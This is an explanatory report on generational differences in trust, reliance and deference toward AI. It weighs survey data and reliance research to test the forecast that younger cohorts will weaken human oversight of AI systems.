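# Generational differences in trust, reliance and deference toward AI systems

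## The forecast and the claims it rests on

People born at different times may differ in how far they believe AI systems (trust), how much they use what those systems produce (reliance), and how readily they let the output settle a question (deference). Researchers have studied how people respond to automated advice for decades, in aviation for example, but the generational question is newer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a child who was seven that month will turn eighteen around 2033, having had access to chatbots for most of their schooling. Some people expect human oversight of AI to weaken as such children come to make up most of the adult population. Oversight here means checking and control of AI by individual users, by professionals who review its output, or by law and regulators.

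In its strongest form, the forecast is that people who learned to write, look things up and weigh advice before chatbots existed can fall back on their older methods and notice when an AI answer falls short of them. People who learned these skills with a chatbot have no such comparison, and question its answers about as often as most people redo a calculator's sums. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the skill people lose to a calculator is narrow and the tool is highly reliable, whereas language models can take over writing, judgement and critical reasoning, which people also need in order to spot a bad answer. People who check less catch fewer errors, which makes the AI look more reliable than it is. Checking also takes time and money. The forecast is that voters, patients and managers will accept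 this while they remember why they wanted the checks, but once those who remember are a minority, nobody will insist on the checks and they will lapse without anyone having decided to give up control.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has voiced parts of this. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that young people "don't really make life decisions" without asking ChatGPT. At a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on July 22, 2025 (News From The States), he described young users who tell the chatbot everything about their lives and then do whatever it says. TechRadar quotes him as saying that collectively deciding to live as AI tells us "feels bad and dangerous", and Zee Business' *‘Bad and Dangerous’* reports that he would be uneasy even if the advice were far better than a human therapist's. These are anecdotes from the head of the company that sells the product, and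 they include no comparison with older users. They also describe two different behaviors, asking a chatbot for advice and doing what it says.

Similar claims appear in the research literature. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) repeats a 2024 finding that Gen Z, the generation born from 1997 on, tends to trust AI-driven recommendations without verifying them. Even if that is true, it does not show a difference between generations, because older people might be just as unlikely to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for policymakers, is more cautious. It raises the possibility that children's early interactions with AI will influence how their skills and habits develop. Elsewhere it reports an argument that a decline in decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and so weaken institutional accountability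 over time. It calls such society-wide effects "highly speculative" and adds that methods to measure them do not yet exist.

### Four claims

For the generational forecast to come true, four things must hold together:

1. Younger cohorts (a cohort is the people born in the same span of years) trust AI more than older cohorts do, or defer to it more.
2. The difference lasts as they grow older.
3. The difference is large enough, and younger people replace older ones fast enough, to move the attitude of the whole public.
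4. A more deferential public ends up with weaker oversight.

A chain like this is weaker than it feels. Suppose a reader finds each claim 70% likely, given that the ones above it in the list are true. The forecast as a whole then gets 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24, or about one chance in four. (The 70% is only an illustration. At 90% apiece the answer is about 0.66.)

The forecast could also well fail and the worry behind it still come true. If people of every age come to rely on AI at about the same pace, oversight could weaken long before today's children are a majority, without any generation gap. There are hints of this among people who did not grow up with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of clinicians who had trained without AI support, in which their ability to detect tumours without it was about 6% lower three months after it arrived. *AI Agents Push Humans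 Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced software developers who treat an AI agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, and who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests.

### A question about two medicines

Trust and reliance are different, though everyday speech and some of the research conflate them. Suppose a woman who takes a daily blood pressure tablet catches a cold and asks a chatbot whether she can also take a decongestant. For her the correct answer is no, and the leaflet in the box warns against it.

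Her *trust* is her belief that the chatbot will give a correct or well-meant answer. She can hold that belief without ever asking it anything. Her *reliance* is the act of using its answer when she decides whether to take the pill, whatever she thinks of the source.

*Deference* goes further. Suppose she half remembers a pharmacist telling her to avoid decongestants, but the chatbot's answer is that the combination is fine. She defers if she lets that answer replace her own judgement, or if she had no view and simply adopts the chatbot's. Philosophers disagree about when this is reasonable. AI preemptionism, as Lange (2025) calls it in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is the view that a reliable system's verdict should replace a person's own reasons altogether. The argument for it is that if a system's track record is reliably better than yours, mixing in your own weaker evidence will tend to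 make you wrong more often. Lange objects that a good record encourages people to assume the system has already taken account of whatever they know, when it may not have, and that an AI system gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human expert is going wrong.

Lange would rather have people treat the output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, they would still follow a proven system by default. They would hold back if the question falls outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, if there is evidence of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they know something that the system plausibly did not take into account. The woman should therefore stop and check because the pharmacist, a comparably reliable authority, has warned her. She should also do so if she forgot to type in a kidney condition.

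She *over-relies* if she follows the answer when it is wrong and she could have done better without it, by reading the leaflet. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is an action, whatever feelings go with it, and that people usually do it unintentionally.

Many such errors come from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. She leaves the leaflet in the box because there is already an answer on the screen. If she asks only about the dose and the reply doesn't mention blood pressure, she may conclude that blood pressure is not a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes both kinds of error with older, non-AI automation. It also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants with more favourable attitudes toward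 AI were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions. The forecast depends on this link between trust and unchecked error. But participants were also less likely to make a correction when it took extra effort, and a designer can change how much effort the task requires for users of any age.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do. Most often, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then can revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that scored reliance against correct answers, 20 of which used this kind of procedure.

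Two simple scores come out of it. The agreement fraction is how often people agree with the AI. The switch fraction is how often they change their first answer after seeing the AI's. Agreement is the cruder score, because someone who already had the same answer agrees without relying on anything. Neither score reveals whether the person was wise to go along. For that, researchers have to sort the cases by who was right, and the informative ones are those where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ in correctness:

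| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person rightly relied on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person wrongly stuck to their own answer (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly stuck to their own answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person wrongly relied on the AI (over-reliance) |

About half of the reviewed studies use an older scoring method that also counts a case as over-reliance when the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer were all wrong. The advice may have changed nothing in such a case. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance from the same behaviour.

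Trust scores are a poor guide to who relies on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and Raees and Papangelis add that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. The woman with the cold may think chatbots are unreliable but ask one anyway because it is Sunday night and the pharmacy is shut, while her father may think they are marvellous and never open one. So if young people reported less trust in AI than their parents did in a poll, we would still know little about which group follows its advice.

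### Reliance that is no mistake

Nothing so far shows that heavy reliance is a fault. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two ways to judge reliance. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the AI turned out to be right and inappropriate if it turned out to be wrong. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if, before the result was known, the AI could be expected to do better than the person. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, so over 100,000 questions the person alone would make about 40,000 mistakes and the AI about one. Judged by outcome, following the AI on that one question was inappropriate. It seems unreasonable to fault someone for that, and Fok and Weld recommend judging the strategy instead.

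Reliance is warranted only when a person has good reason to expect the system to do better than they would. That depends on the particular question as well as the system's average accuracy. In Fok and Weld's example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Whether reliance is warranted also depends on how easy the answer is to check. A woman with the leaflet in her hand is less justified in taking a chatbot's word than one who would have to wait until Monday to ask anybody.

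The forecast is complicated by the possibility that young people are right to follow AI more than their elders do. If the AI is more accurate than they are on the questions they bring to it, the young have the better policy and the old are making the mistake. Laboratory results can hide this because experimenters can observe over-reliance only when the advice is wrong. In about a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the AI was simulated, which lets researchers decide when it errs. A habit of following AI that serves someone well with a good system at home can look like gullibility in such a test.

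A worry about the public as a whole remains. Each person may be right to follow an accurate system, but somebody still has to establish that it is accurate and notice when it stops being so. Lange argues that accuracy is a reason to keep human control, apart from any moral or political reasons, because deference is justified only while someone can spot the exceptions. But Fok and Weld think it naive to call a person's role meaningful oversight when the AI far outperforms that person and its explanations mainly induce blind trust.

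### What kind of evidence bears on which claim

The forecast depends on a *cohort effect*, which is a lasting difference that comes from when a person was born and grew up. Researchers who study social change distinguish this from age and period effects. An *age effect* is a difference that comes from being at a certain stage of life, and it fades or grows as a person gets older. A *period effect* is a change that occurs in people of all ages at about the same time.

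Surveys can show whether younger people trust AI more, as long as they ask all ages the same questions. It is harder to show whether younger people defer to AI more. Usage records show who asks a chatbot and for what, but not who would have overruled it, so the best evidence comes from experiments that give younger and older adults the same advice, some of it wrong. Studies of children show where habits might begin. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report that by age seven, children say they prefer a smart device to the people around them, including teachers and parents, as a source of facts. This is a stated preference that covers only facts, and it may not last into adulthood.

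The evidence is bound to be thinnest on whether the difference lasts. A single survey cannot separate the effect of being young from the effect of being born recently, and even repeated surveys can separate age, period and cohort effects only with outside assumptions. Chatbots have been widely used for only four years. Most reliance experiments score each decision on its own, and Raees and Papangelis say there has been little research on how reliance develops over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the difficulty of telling short-term adjustment from lasting change among the main problems for policymakers. *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children*, from Oxford CCAI, a group that works on child-centred AI, finds significant gaps in that report's coverage of how AI affects children's autonomy.

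The pace of generational replacement can mostly be calculated from birth and death rates and the size of the gap between generations. The history of other attitudes suggests how often such gaps persist.

The claim that a deferential public will lead to weaker oversight needs its own evidence: studies of professionals who review AI output, polls on what people want regulators to do, and the law itself. Someone can follow a chatbot's advice and still vote for strict rules. Some rules already address users' over-trust. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers override the output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes a postponement under which these rules apply to one group of high-risk uses, those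 in the Act's Annex III, only from 2 December 2027. Such a duty does not lapse when users become more trusting, but it does depend on legislators who keep it in force and overseers who continue to check the systems.

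## What adults of different ages say about trusting AI

In the United States, younger adults are somewhat more likely than older ones to say they trust the information AI gives them. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 US adults by telephone from March 19 to 23, 2026, and asked how much of the time they think they can trust information from AI. The share who answered "most of the time" or "almost all of the time" was 26% for Gen Z, 25% for millennials (born 1981 to 1996), 21% for Gen X (1965 to 1980), 15% for baby boomers (1946 to 1964) and 6% for the oldest group (1928 to 1945).

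Trust differs little among the younger generations. The margin of error is 3.3 points for the whole sample and larger for any one generation. If Gen Z made up about a fifth of the sample, roughly its share of the adult population, its margin was about 7 points. The 11-point gap between Gen Z and baby boomers is therefore probably real, but the 5-point gap between Gen Z and Gen X could easily be chance. Even Gen Z doesn't trust AI much. About as many of its members said they could "hardly ever" trust AI's information (25%) as said they usually could, and their most common answer, like every other generation's, was "only some of the time".

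Young adults are warier of AI's effects on society than adults 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 US adults from the center's standing panel, conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. Only 14% of the younger group and 15% of the older group expected a positive impact.

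### Answers and consequences

These two results are compatible because one question is about whether AI's answers are right and the other is about how AI will affect the country. The polls took place a month apart and describe nearly the same group, since almost all the Gen Z adults in the March poll were between 18 and 29. A 25-year-old translator may find that AI translations are usually accurate and dread the next 20 years for that reason. Her grandfather, who thinks AI's answers are nonsense, has less reason to worry that it will replace people.

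People who say they know more about AI tend to both trust it more and worry about it more. In a Quinnipiac University survey, 25% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information most or almost all of the time, and 50% were very concerned about AI. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 12% and 31%. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split across 47 countries, with people having more faith in the technical ability of AI systems than in their safety or their effects on society.

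However, people who trust AI's answers also tend to be more optimistic about its consequences. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on a poll of 1,090 US adults from November 7 to 9, 2025. Most of those who had at least some trust in AI's information thought AI would make society better over the next 20 years, compared with 5% of those who had no trust in it. If young adults trust the answers more and still expect worse consequences, something else must be lowering their expectations.

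Older people's uncertainty explains part of the age gap in pessimism about AI in the Pew Research Center figures. Of those 65 and over, 21% said they were not sure how AI would affect society, against 8% of adults under 30. Excluding those who were unsure, 52% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 44%, 43% and 44% of the three older groups. This shrinks the gap between the youngest and oldest groups from 13 points to 8, and the three older groups barely differ.

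The same survey asked how AI would affect people personally. A negative impact was expected by 37% of adults under 30, compared with 28% of those 65 and over, but 29% of the older group were unsure. Among people with a view, the shares were nearly the same, at 42% and 39%.

Other pollsters find less pessimism peculiar to the young. This is how the generations answered Quinnipiac University on five points (all figures are percentages):

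| Generation | Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | Hardly ever trust it | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | Expect more harm than good in daily life | Expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 26 | 25 | 78 | 55 | 81 |
| Millennials | 25 | 26 | 81 | 52 | 71 |
| Gen X | 21 | 23 | 79 | 57 | 67 |
| Baby boomers | 15 | 33 | 82 | 58 | 66 |
| Born 1928–1945 | 6 | 39 | 72 | 48 | 57 |

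Concern is about equal from Gen Z to the baby boomers, and so is the expectation of harm in daily life. Only on jobs do Gen Z stand apart. (The oldest group is a special case. Half of them said they knew hardly anything about AI, and 30% gave no opinion on harm and good in daily life.)

Like Pew Research Center, NORC asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. It found that 52% of adults under 30 thought AI would make society worse, compared with 54% of all adults. Pew let respondents answer that good and bad would be equal, while NORC offered "not much difference" instead. Pew's result deserves more weight because its sample is nearly five times larger. Together, the surveys suggest that young Americans are somewhat more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, though the size of the gap depends a good deal on the wording.

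### Polls without a steady gradient

The age gap in trust also depends on how the question is worded. When NORC asked how much people trust the information AI provides, 55% of those aged 18 to 29 answered "some" or "a lot", compared with 42% of those aged 30 to 44, 55% of those aged 45 to 59, and 50% of those 60 and over. Trust was lowest among those aged 30 to 44, and the youngest adults were level with those aged 45 to 59.

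NORC's analysts suggest that the dip among 30-to-44-year-olds, who are mostly millennials, arises because they are old enough to have seen technology bubbles burst. But millennials in the Quinnipiac University poll trusted AI's information as much as Gen Z did. A sample of 1,090 split into four age groups also gives each group a margin of error of at least about six points, so the dip may be partly due to chance.

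People who use AI trust it far more than people who don't, and this could account for most of the difference in trust between age groups. In the NORC poll, 80% of those who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, as did 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. Adults under 30 were also more likely to use AI at least occasionally (73%) than those 60 and over (50%).

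A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Across all users, about 68% had some or a lot of trust. Suppose trust depended only on whether someone used AI, and age made no difference of its own. Then the share trusting it would be

- under 30: 0.73 × 68% + 0.27 × 20% ≈ 55%
- 60 and over: 0.50 × 68% + 0.50 × 20% = 44%

The poll's actual figures were 55% and 50%, a gap of 5 points. Differences in AI use alone would produce a gap of 11 points, so older people trusted AI slightly more than their use of it would suggest. This calculation treats all users alike, but young users probably use AI more often, and accounting for that would widen the predicted gap.

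Trust should then differ little by age in a survey of AI users only, and it did in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). The survey, run in June 2026 through the online panel Prolific, covered 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. The share who trust AI in general was 35% at ages 18 to 24, 30% at 25 to 34, 34% at 35 to 44, 30% at 45 to 54, 39% at 55 to 64 and 39% at 65 and over. If anything, trust was higher in the two oldest groups, but the 65-and-over group had only 72 people and a margin of error of 11 points.

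Older users, however, are a self-selected group. Most 70-year-olds do not use chatbots, so those who do are unusually keen, while a 20-year-old may use one because everybody on their course does. Comparing only users therefore compares the keenest older people with ordinary young people, and may hide a difference that exists in the wider population. Zou also notes that data collected at a single time cannot show whether using an assistant raises people's trust or whether trusting people are more likely to start using one. If use does raise trust, the gap between generations should narrow as more older people adopt the tools, and the forecast's first claim would no longer hold even if young people trusted AI as much as before.

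YouGov polled 1,287 US adults online on December 4, 2025, and found that 31% trusted AI's recommendations and information at least somewhat, while 41% did not. Four days later, it asked a separate sample about AI that makes decisions or takes actions, and trust was lower, at 18%. Gen Z were again a little more trusting than the public as a whole, at 26%, but again more of them (43%) were distrustful.

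### Bigger gaps abroad

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) found the widest recorded gap between young and old people's trust in AI, in Britain. Edelman, a public relations firm that has measured trust for many years, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between October 17 and 27, 2025. It asked how much they trusted AI on a nine-point scale and counted anyone who chose one of the top four points as trusting it.

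The table shows the results beside Edelman's (2026) general trust index, the average percentage of people who trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations.

| Country | Trust AI, 18–34 (%) | 35–54 (%) | 55+ (%) | Gap, youngest to oldest (points) | All adults (%) | General trust index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 59 | 39 | 18 | 41 | 36 | 44 |
| Germany | 53 | 45 | 29 | 24 | 39 | 44 |
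| US | 40 | 35 | 23 | 17 | 32 | 47 |
| Brazil | 68 | 71 | 60 | 8 | 67 | 56 |
| China | 88 | 86 | 86 | 2 | 87 | 80 |

With about 300 people in each age group, the margin of error is five or six points. China's 2-point gap could therefore be due to chance, but Britain's 41-point gap is far too large for that.

The British and American rows are the most useful to compare because adults in the two countries use much the same chatbots in the same language, and their overall trust is about equal. But young Britons are 19 points more trusting than young Americans, while Britons aged 55 and over are, if anything, less trusting than Americans of that age. If early contact with the technology produced trust by itself, young people in both countries should show similar levels of trust. Something about the country matters at least as much as birth year.

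China is an even clearer example. People there aged 55 and over are more than twice as likely to trust AI as Americans under 35. This comparison calls for some caution because Chinese survey respondents tend to report high trust in general. The age gap within China is also limited, since 86% of the oldest group trust AI, which leaves little room for younger people to trust it more. In addition, an online survey misses older people who don't use the internet. In countries where there are many of them, which may include Brazil and China, they are probably the people least comfortable with technology, so the true age gap could be larger than the table suggests.

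General trust in institutions lines up with overall trust in AI, at least to the extent that China and Brazil rank first and second on both. It doesn't explain the age gap in AI trust, because Britain and Germany have the same general trust score but very different age gaps.

The share of young American adults who trust AI is 26% in Quinnipiac University's poll, 40% in Edelman's and 55% in NORC's, so the absolute level means little. Someone who finds chatbots useful but double-checks them could answer "some trust" in one poll and "only some of the time" in another without contradiction. Gaps between age groups within one poll are safer to use than levels, though they also vary from poll to poll.

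*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It counts people as trusting AI if they are at least somewhat willing to trust AI systems, for instance by relying on their output or sharing information with them, so it mixes trust with willingness to rely on AI. By that measure, 51% of people aged 18 to 34 trust AI, compared with 48% of those aged 35 to 54 and 38% of those 55 and over.

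Trust differs by income, AI training and education at least as much as it does by age, where the gap between youngest and oldest is 13 points. Trust is 69% among people with high incomes and 32% among those with low incomes. It is 60% among people with some AI training and 37% among those without, and 52% among people with a university education and 39% among those without. Age is related to these factors. Younger people are more likely to have had AI training, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG report, so training may explain part of the age gap.

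Trust also varies by country. Gillespie and colleagues, who ran the survey, measured trust at 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones, and the gap persisted when they controlled for age and education. Emerging economies also tend to have younger populations. If the young respondents in a worldwide sample come disproportionately from countries where people of all ages trust AI more, part of the 13-point age gap is really a difference between countries.

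### Why young Americans are wary

Fear for jobs is the obvious explanation for Gen Z's distrust of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 81% of Gen Z respondents said AI would probably reduce the number of jobs, compared with 71% of millennials and 57% of the oldest group. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) describes how graduates in the spring of 2026 booed commencement speakers who praised AI, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

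Few young Americans say they have lost a job to AI. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, which Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab ran from July 29 to August 4, 2026. In it, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI, but only 3% said it had happened to them. Talev adds that, according to research, the actual share of job losses from AI is lower than such beliefs imply.

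Young workers are also no more worried than older ones about losing their jobs to AI. Among employed adults in the Quinnipiac University poll, 26% of Gen Z were at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, compared with 34% of millennials, 25% of Gen X and 35% of baby boomers. But this question left out people still looking for a first job, who arguably have the most to fear. In the Axios poll, 78% of young adults said finding a job now would be difficult.

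The jobs explanation has a more serious problem, because Gen Z are not more concerned about AI overall. They are 15 points more likely than baby boomers to expect fewer jobs, but 78% of them are concerned about AI, compared with 82% of baby boomers. If job fears made young people warier of AI in general, we would expect Gen Z to be the more concerned group. Job fears may well explain part of young people's narrower expectations about what AI will do to society.

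The amount of exposure to AI can't be what makes young Americans more pessimistic about it. In the Pew Research Center survey, adults aged 30 to 49 used chatbots about as much as those under 30 (34% and 31% used one daily), but 39% of the older group expected AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 48% of the younger group. Heavier use also went with more optimism in the NORC poll, where 66% of daily users thought AI would make society better, compared with 19% of people who never used it.

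Pew Research Center asked adults whether using chatbots helps or hurts their creativity. Among all adults under 30, 25% said it helps and 20% said it hurts. Only 2% of those 65 and over said it hurts, but most people that age don't use chatbots. Among users alone, the share who said chatbots hurt their creativity was about 30% for those under 30, 23% at ages 30 to 49, 17% at 50 to 64 and 9% at 65 and over. Age differences in who uses chatbots therefore don't explain the decline.

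Stewart and Tanner cite a September 2025 Pew survey in which 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively and 58% expected it to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Both figures were roughly 20 points higher than those for people 65 and over, a wider gap than the one on society as a whole. Stewart and Tanner also cite a workplace survey in which 46% of Gen Z workers said AI was making them "dumber", compared with 39% of all workers.

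Young users most often report downsides to using chatbots, which is evidence against the forecast's assumption that people who learn with a chatbot will not notice them. The evidence is weak, though, because these young adults did most of their schooling before chatbots existed and still have something to compare them with.

Stewart and Tanner argue most strongly for distrust of institutions as the explanation. They cite a 2023 Brookings analysis in which the youngest Americans had lost confidence in large technology firms faster than any other group, and say that people who grew up with social media have reason to doubt the next invention from the same companies. The 47-country data offer some support for a link between trust in institutions and trust in AI. In a statistical model of trust, the strongest factor was the combined belief that existing laws make AI safe and that governments,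 companies and universities will use it in the public interest. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, the next largest. This support is limited, because confidence that technology companies will use AI well is already close to trusting AI.

Young Americans do not stand out for this kind of distrust, however. Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests. The share who said no was 52% among Gen Z, 56% among millennials, 46% among Gen X, 43% among baby boomers and 19% among the oldest group. Most of the difference by age comes from people who said they didn't know enough to answer, who made up 39% of Gen Z and 76% of the oldest group. Among those who answered yes or no, about 87% of Gen Z and at least 90% of every older generation said no. Distrust of institutions would also be an odd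 reason for young people to trust the answers from these companies' products more than older people do.

Young Americans may also be gloomy about most things, including AI. In the Axios poll, 48% rated the national economy as poor and 36% trusted neither party to bring down the cost of living. Generation Lab's chief executive told Talev that young people are "kind of thumbs-down on everything" and that AI is an easy thing to blame. But the poll included nobody over 34, so it cannot show that the young are gloomier than older people. In the same poll, 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year before, which suggests that their misgivings do not stop them from using it.

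The best-supported explanations are fears about jobs and people's sense of how chatbots affect their own thinking, and both may contribute. None of these surveys tested the explanations against one another in the same people, which would be necessary to settle the question.

### What one survey cannot show

Among Gen Z, 26% mostly trust AI's information, compared with 15% of baby boomers. This 11-point gap could develop in at least three ways. Gen Z may keep their trust into old age, as the forecast requires. They may lose it by the time they are 70, if they trust AI because they are young and have less to lose from a wrong answer about a pension or a heart drug. Or baby boomers may catch up within a few years as they start using the tools. A poll from March 2026 can't show which of these will happen.

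The forecast also covers today's children, whom none of these polls includes. The youngest adults in the Quinnipiac University sample were born in 2008 and were 14 when ChatGPT appeared, while the oldest of Gen Z were about 25. Gen Z adults first encountered chatbots as teenagers or adults, after learning to read, write and look things up without them.

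## Do younger people want less control over AI?

Young Americans want rules on AI about as much as older Americans do, but they seem more willing to accept *delegation*, which means giving an AI system the authority to make a decision that a person or institution makes now. The most alarming figures on delegation come from a weak poll. The forecast depends on these preferences as well as on whether people trust AI.

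### Support for rules

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of Americans, about three-quarters of every generation from Gen Z to the baby boomers said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the oldest group, 55% said so and 36% gave no opinion. Among people with an opinion, between 82% and 87% of every generation said the government was not doing enough.

This table shows the answers to three of the poll's questions (all figures are percentages):

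| Generation | Government not doing enough to regulate AI | Oppose the military using AI to select targets | Support it | Would ban AI images and audio in political ads, or require disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 78 | 69 | 24 | 90 |
| Millennials | 75 | 60 | 27 | 81 |
| Gen X | 76 | 47 | 42 | 82 |
| Baby boomers | 74 | 40 | 49 | 86 |
| Born 1928–1945 | 55 | 32 | 47 | 61 |

Americans' views on AI regulation differ far more by party than by age. The share who said the government was not doing enough was 88% among Democrats and 59% among Republicans, a gap of 29 points. The gap between Gen Z and baby boomers was 4 points.

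The question has no "too much" option, so people who think there is already too much regulation have to answer "enough". The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) offered "too much" as a separate answer in February and March 2026, and only 8% of US adults chose it, while 65% said the government had done too little.

The generations differ most over military AI. Gen Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while baby boomers and the oldest group leaned in favour. Gen Z also opposed military use of AI for surveillance (58% to 36%), which baby boomers supported (53% to 36%). Some of this may reflect how people feel about the armed forces or the party in power, since Republicans supported AI target selection by 56% to 27% and Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Still, Gen Z is supposed to be the most deferential generation, yet it objects most to giving AI a part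 in a decision as grave as whom to kill.

Young and old also mostly agree that AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), between 61% and 65% of every age group said it was advancing too quickly. Other pollsters have found age differences, but in opposite directions:

- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC in September 2026. Overall, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 and over.
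- Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* has the reverse. Registered voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think the use of AI was moving too fast.
- YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults, though majorities of all ages thought it too quick.

With results this mixed, there is probably no large age gap on the question of pace.

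Most voters prefer rules to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, reports on a poll of 1,007 likely voters who chose between pairs of policies. Most pairs were presented with the strongest objection to each policy. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. A temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

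These totals make it unlikely that a large bloc of young voters wants AI left unregulated. If people under 40 made up 30% of the sample, at most 27% of them could have chosen no regulation over safety standards, and the share would be that high only if nobody older made the same choice.

Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to weaken the wish for limits either. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, scored Americans on their knowledge of AI. High scorers were more likely than others to see the risks as good reasons not to develop expert-level or superhuman AI. Young adults are also becoming more critical as AI spreads. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

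### A poll on handing power to AI

The claim that young people would give up control to AI rests mostly on a poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, conducted from October 31 to November 2, 2025. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, and Rasmussen Reports ran it and published the results as *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025).

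The first question was whether people would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy. Two more questions proposed letting AI determine individual rights and letting it control the world's largest militaries. The percentages in favour were:

| Age | Most public policy | Individual rights | Largest militaries |
|---|---|---|---|
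| 18–24 | 48 | 39 | 40 |
| 25–29 | 53 | 42 | 37 |
| 30–34 | 36 | 34 | 32 |
| 35–39 | 27 | 28 | 30 |

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute called this the early emergence of an "AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans.

The poll cannot show a difference between young and old, because it included nobody over 39. The age pattern among its respondents also doesn't fit the forecast well. Support for AI control of policy was highest at ages 25 to 29, but those people were already between 22 and 26 when ChatGPT appeared, so growing up with chatbots cannot explain their willingness to hand over power.

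The poll's sponsor, the Heartland Institute, had a reason to welcome an alarming result. Its press release, *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025), describes the centre that ran the project as confronting threats to individual liberty and free-market capitalism. That alone doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the wording of the questions also favours a yes answer. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), respondents were first told that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, and that some people suggest a more influential role for AI. They were then asked to imagine that AI "continues to improve". The military question said the purpose of the handover was to reduce deaths from war. None of the questions included an argument against the idea.

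A comparison with Quinnipiac's poll suggests that Rasmussen's figures are inflated. About 39% of under-30s in the Rasmussen poll would let AI control the world's largest militaries, but only 24% of Gen Z in Quinnipiac's poll supported using AI to select targets, a far smaller power. Support for military AI also falls with age in the Rasmussen poll but rises with age in Quinnipiac's. However, someone could favour an AI that prevents wars and oppose one that picks targets.

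### Bogus answers from "young" respondents

The way the Rasmussen poll reached young people may be another weakness. Rasmussen Reports places automated calls to random telephone numbers and uses an online panel to reach people who have given up their landlines. Few people under 40 have a landline, so most of this sample probably came from the panel. If the panel's members signed themselves up, as is usual for such panels, the poll is partly *opt-in*, and opt-in polls are especially unreliable about young people.

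Some people join opt-in survey panels for the small rewards and click through surveys without answering truthfully. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero.

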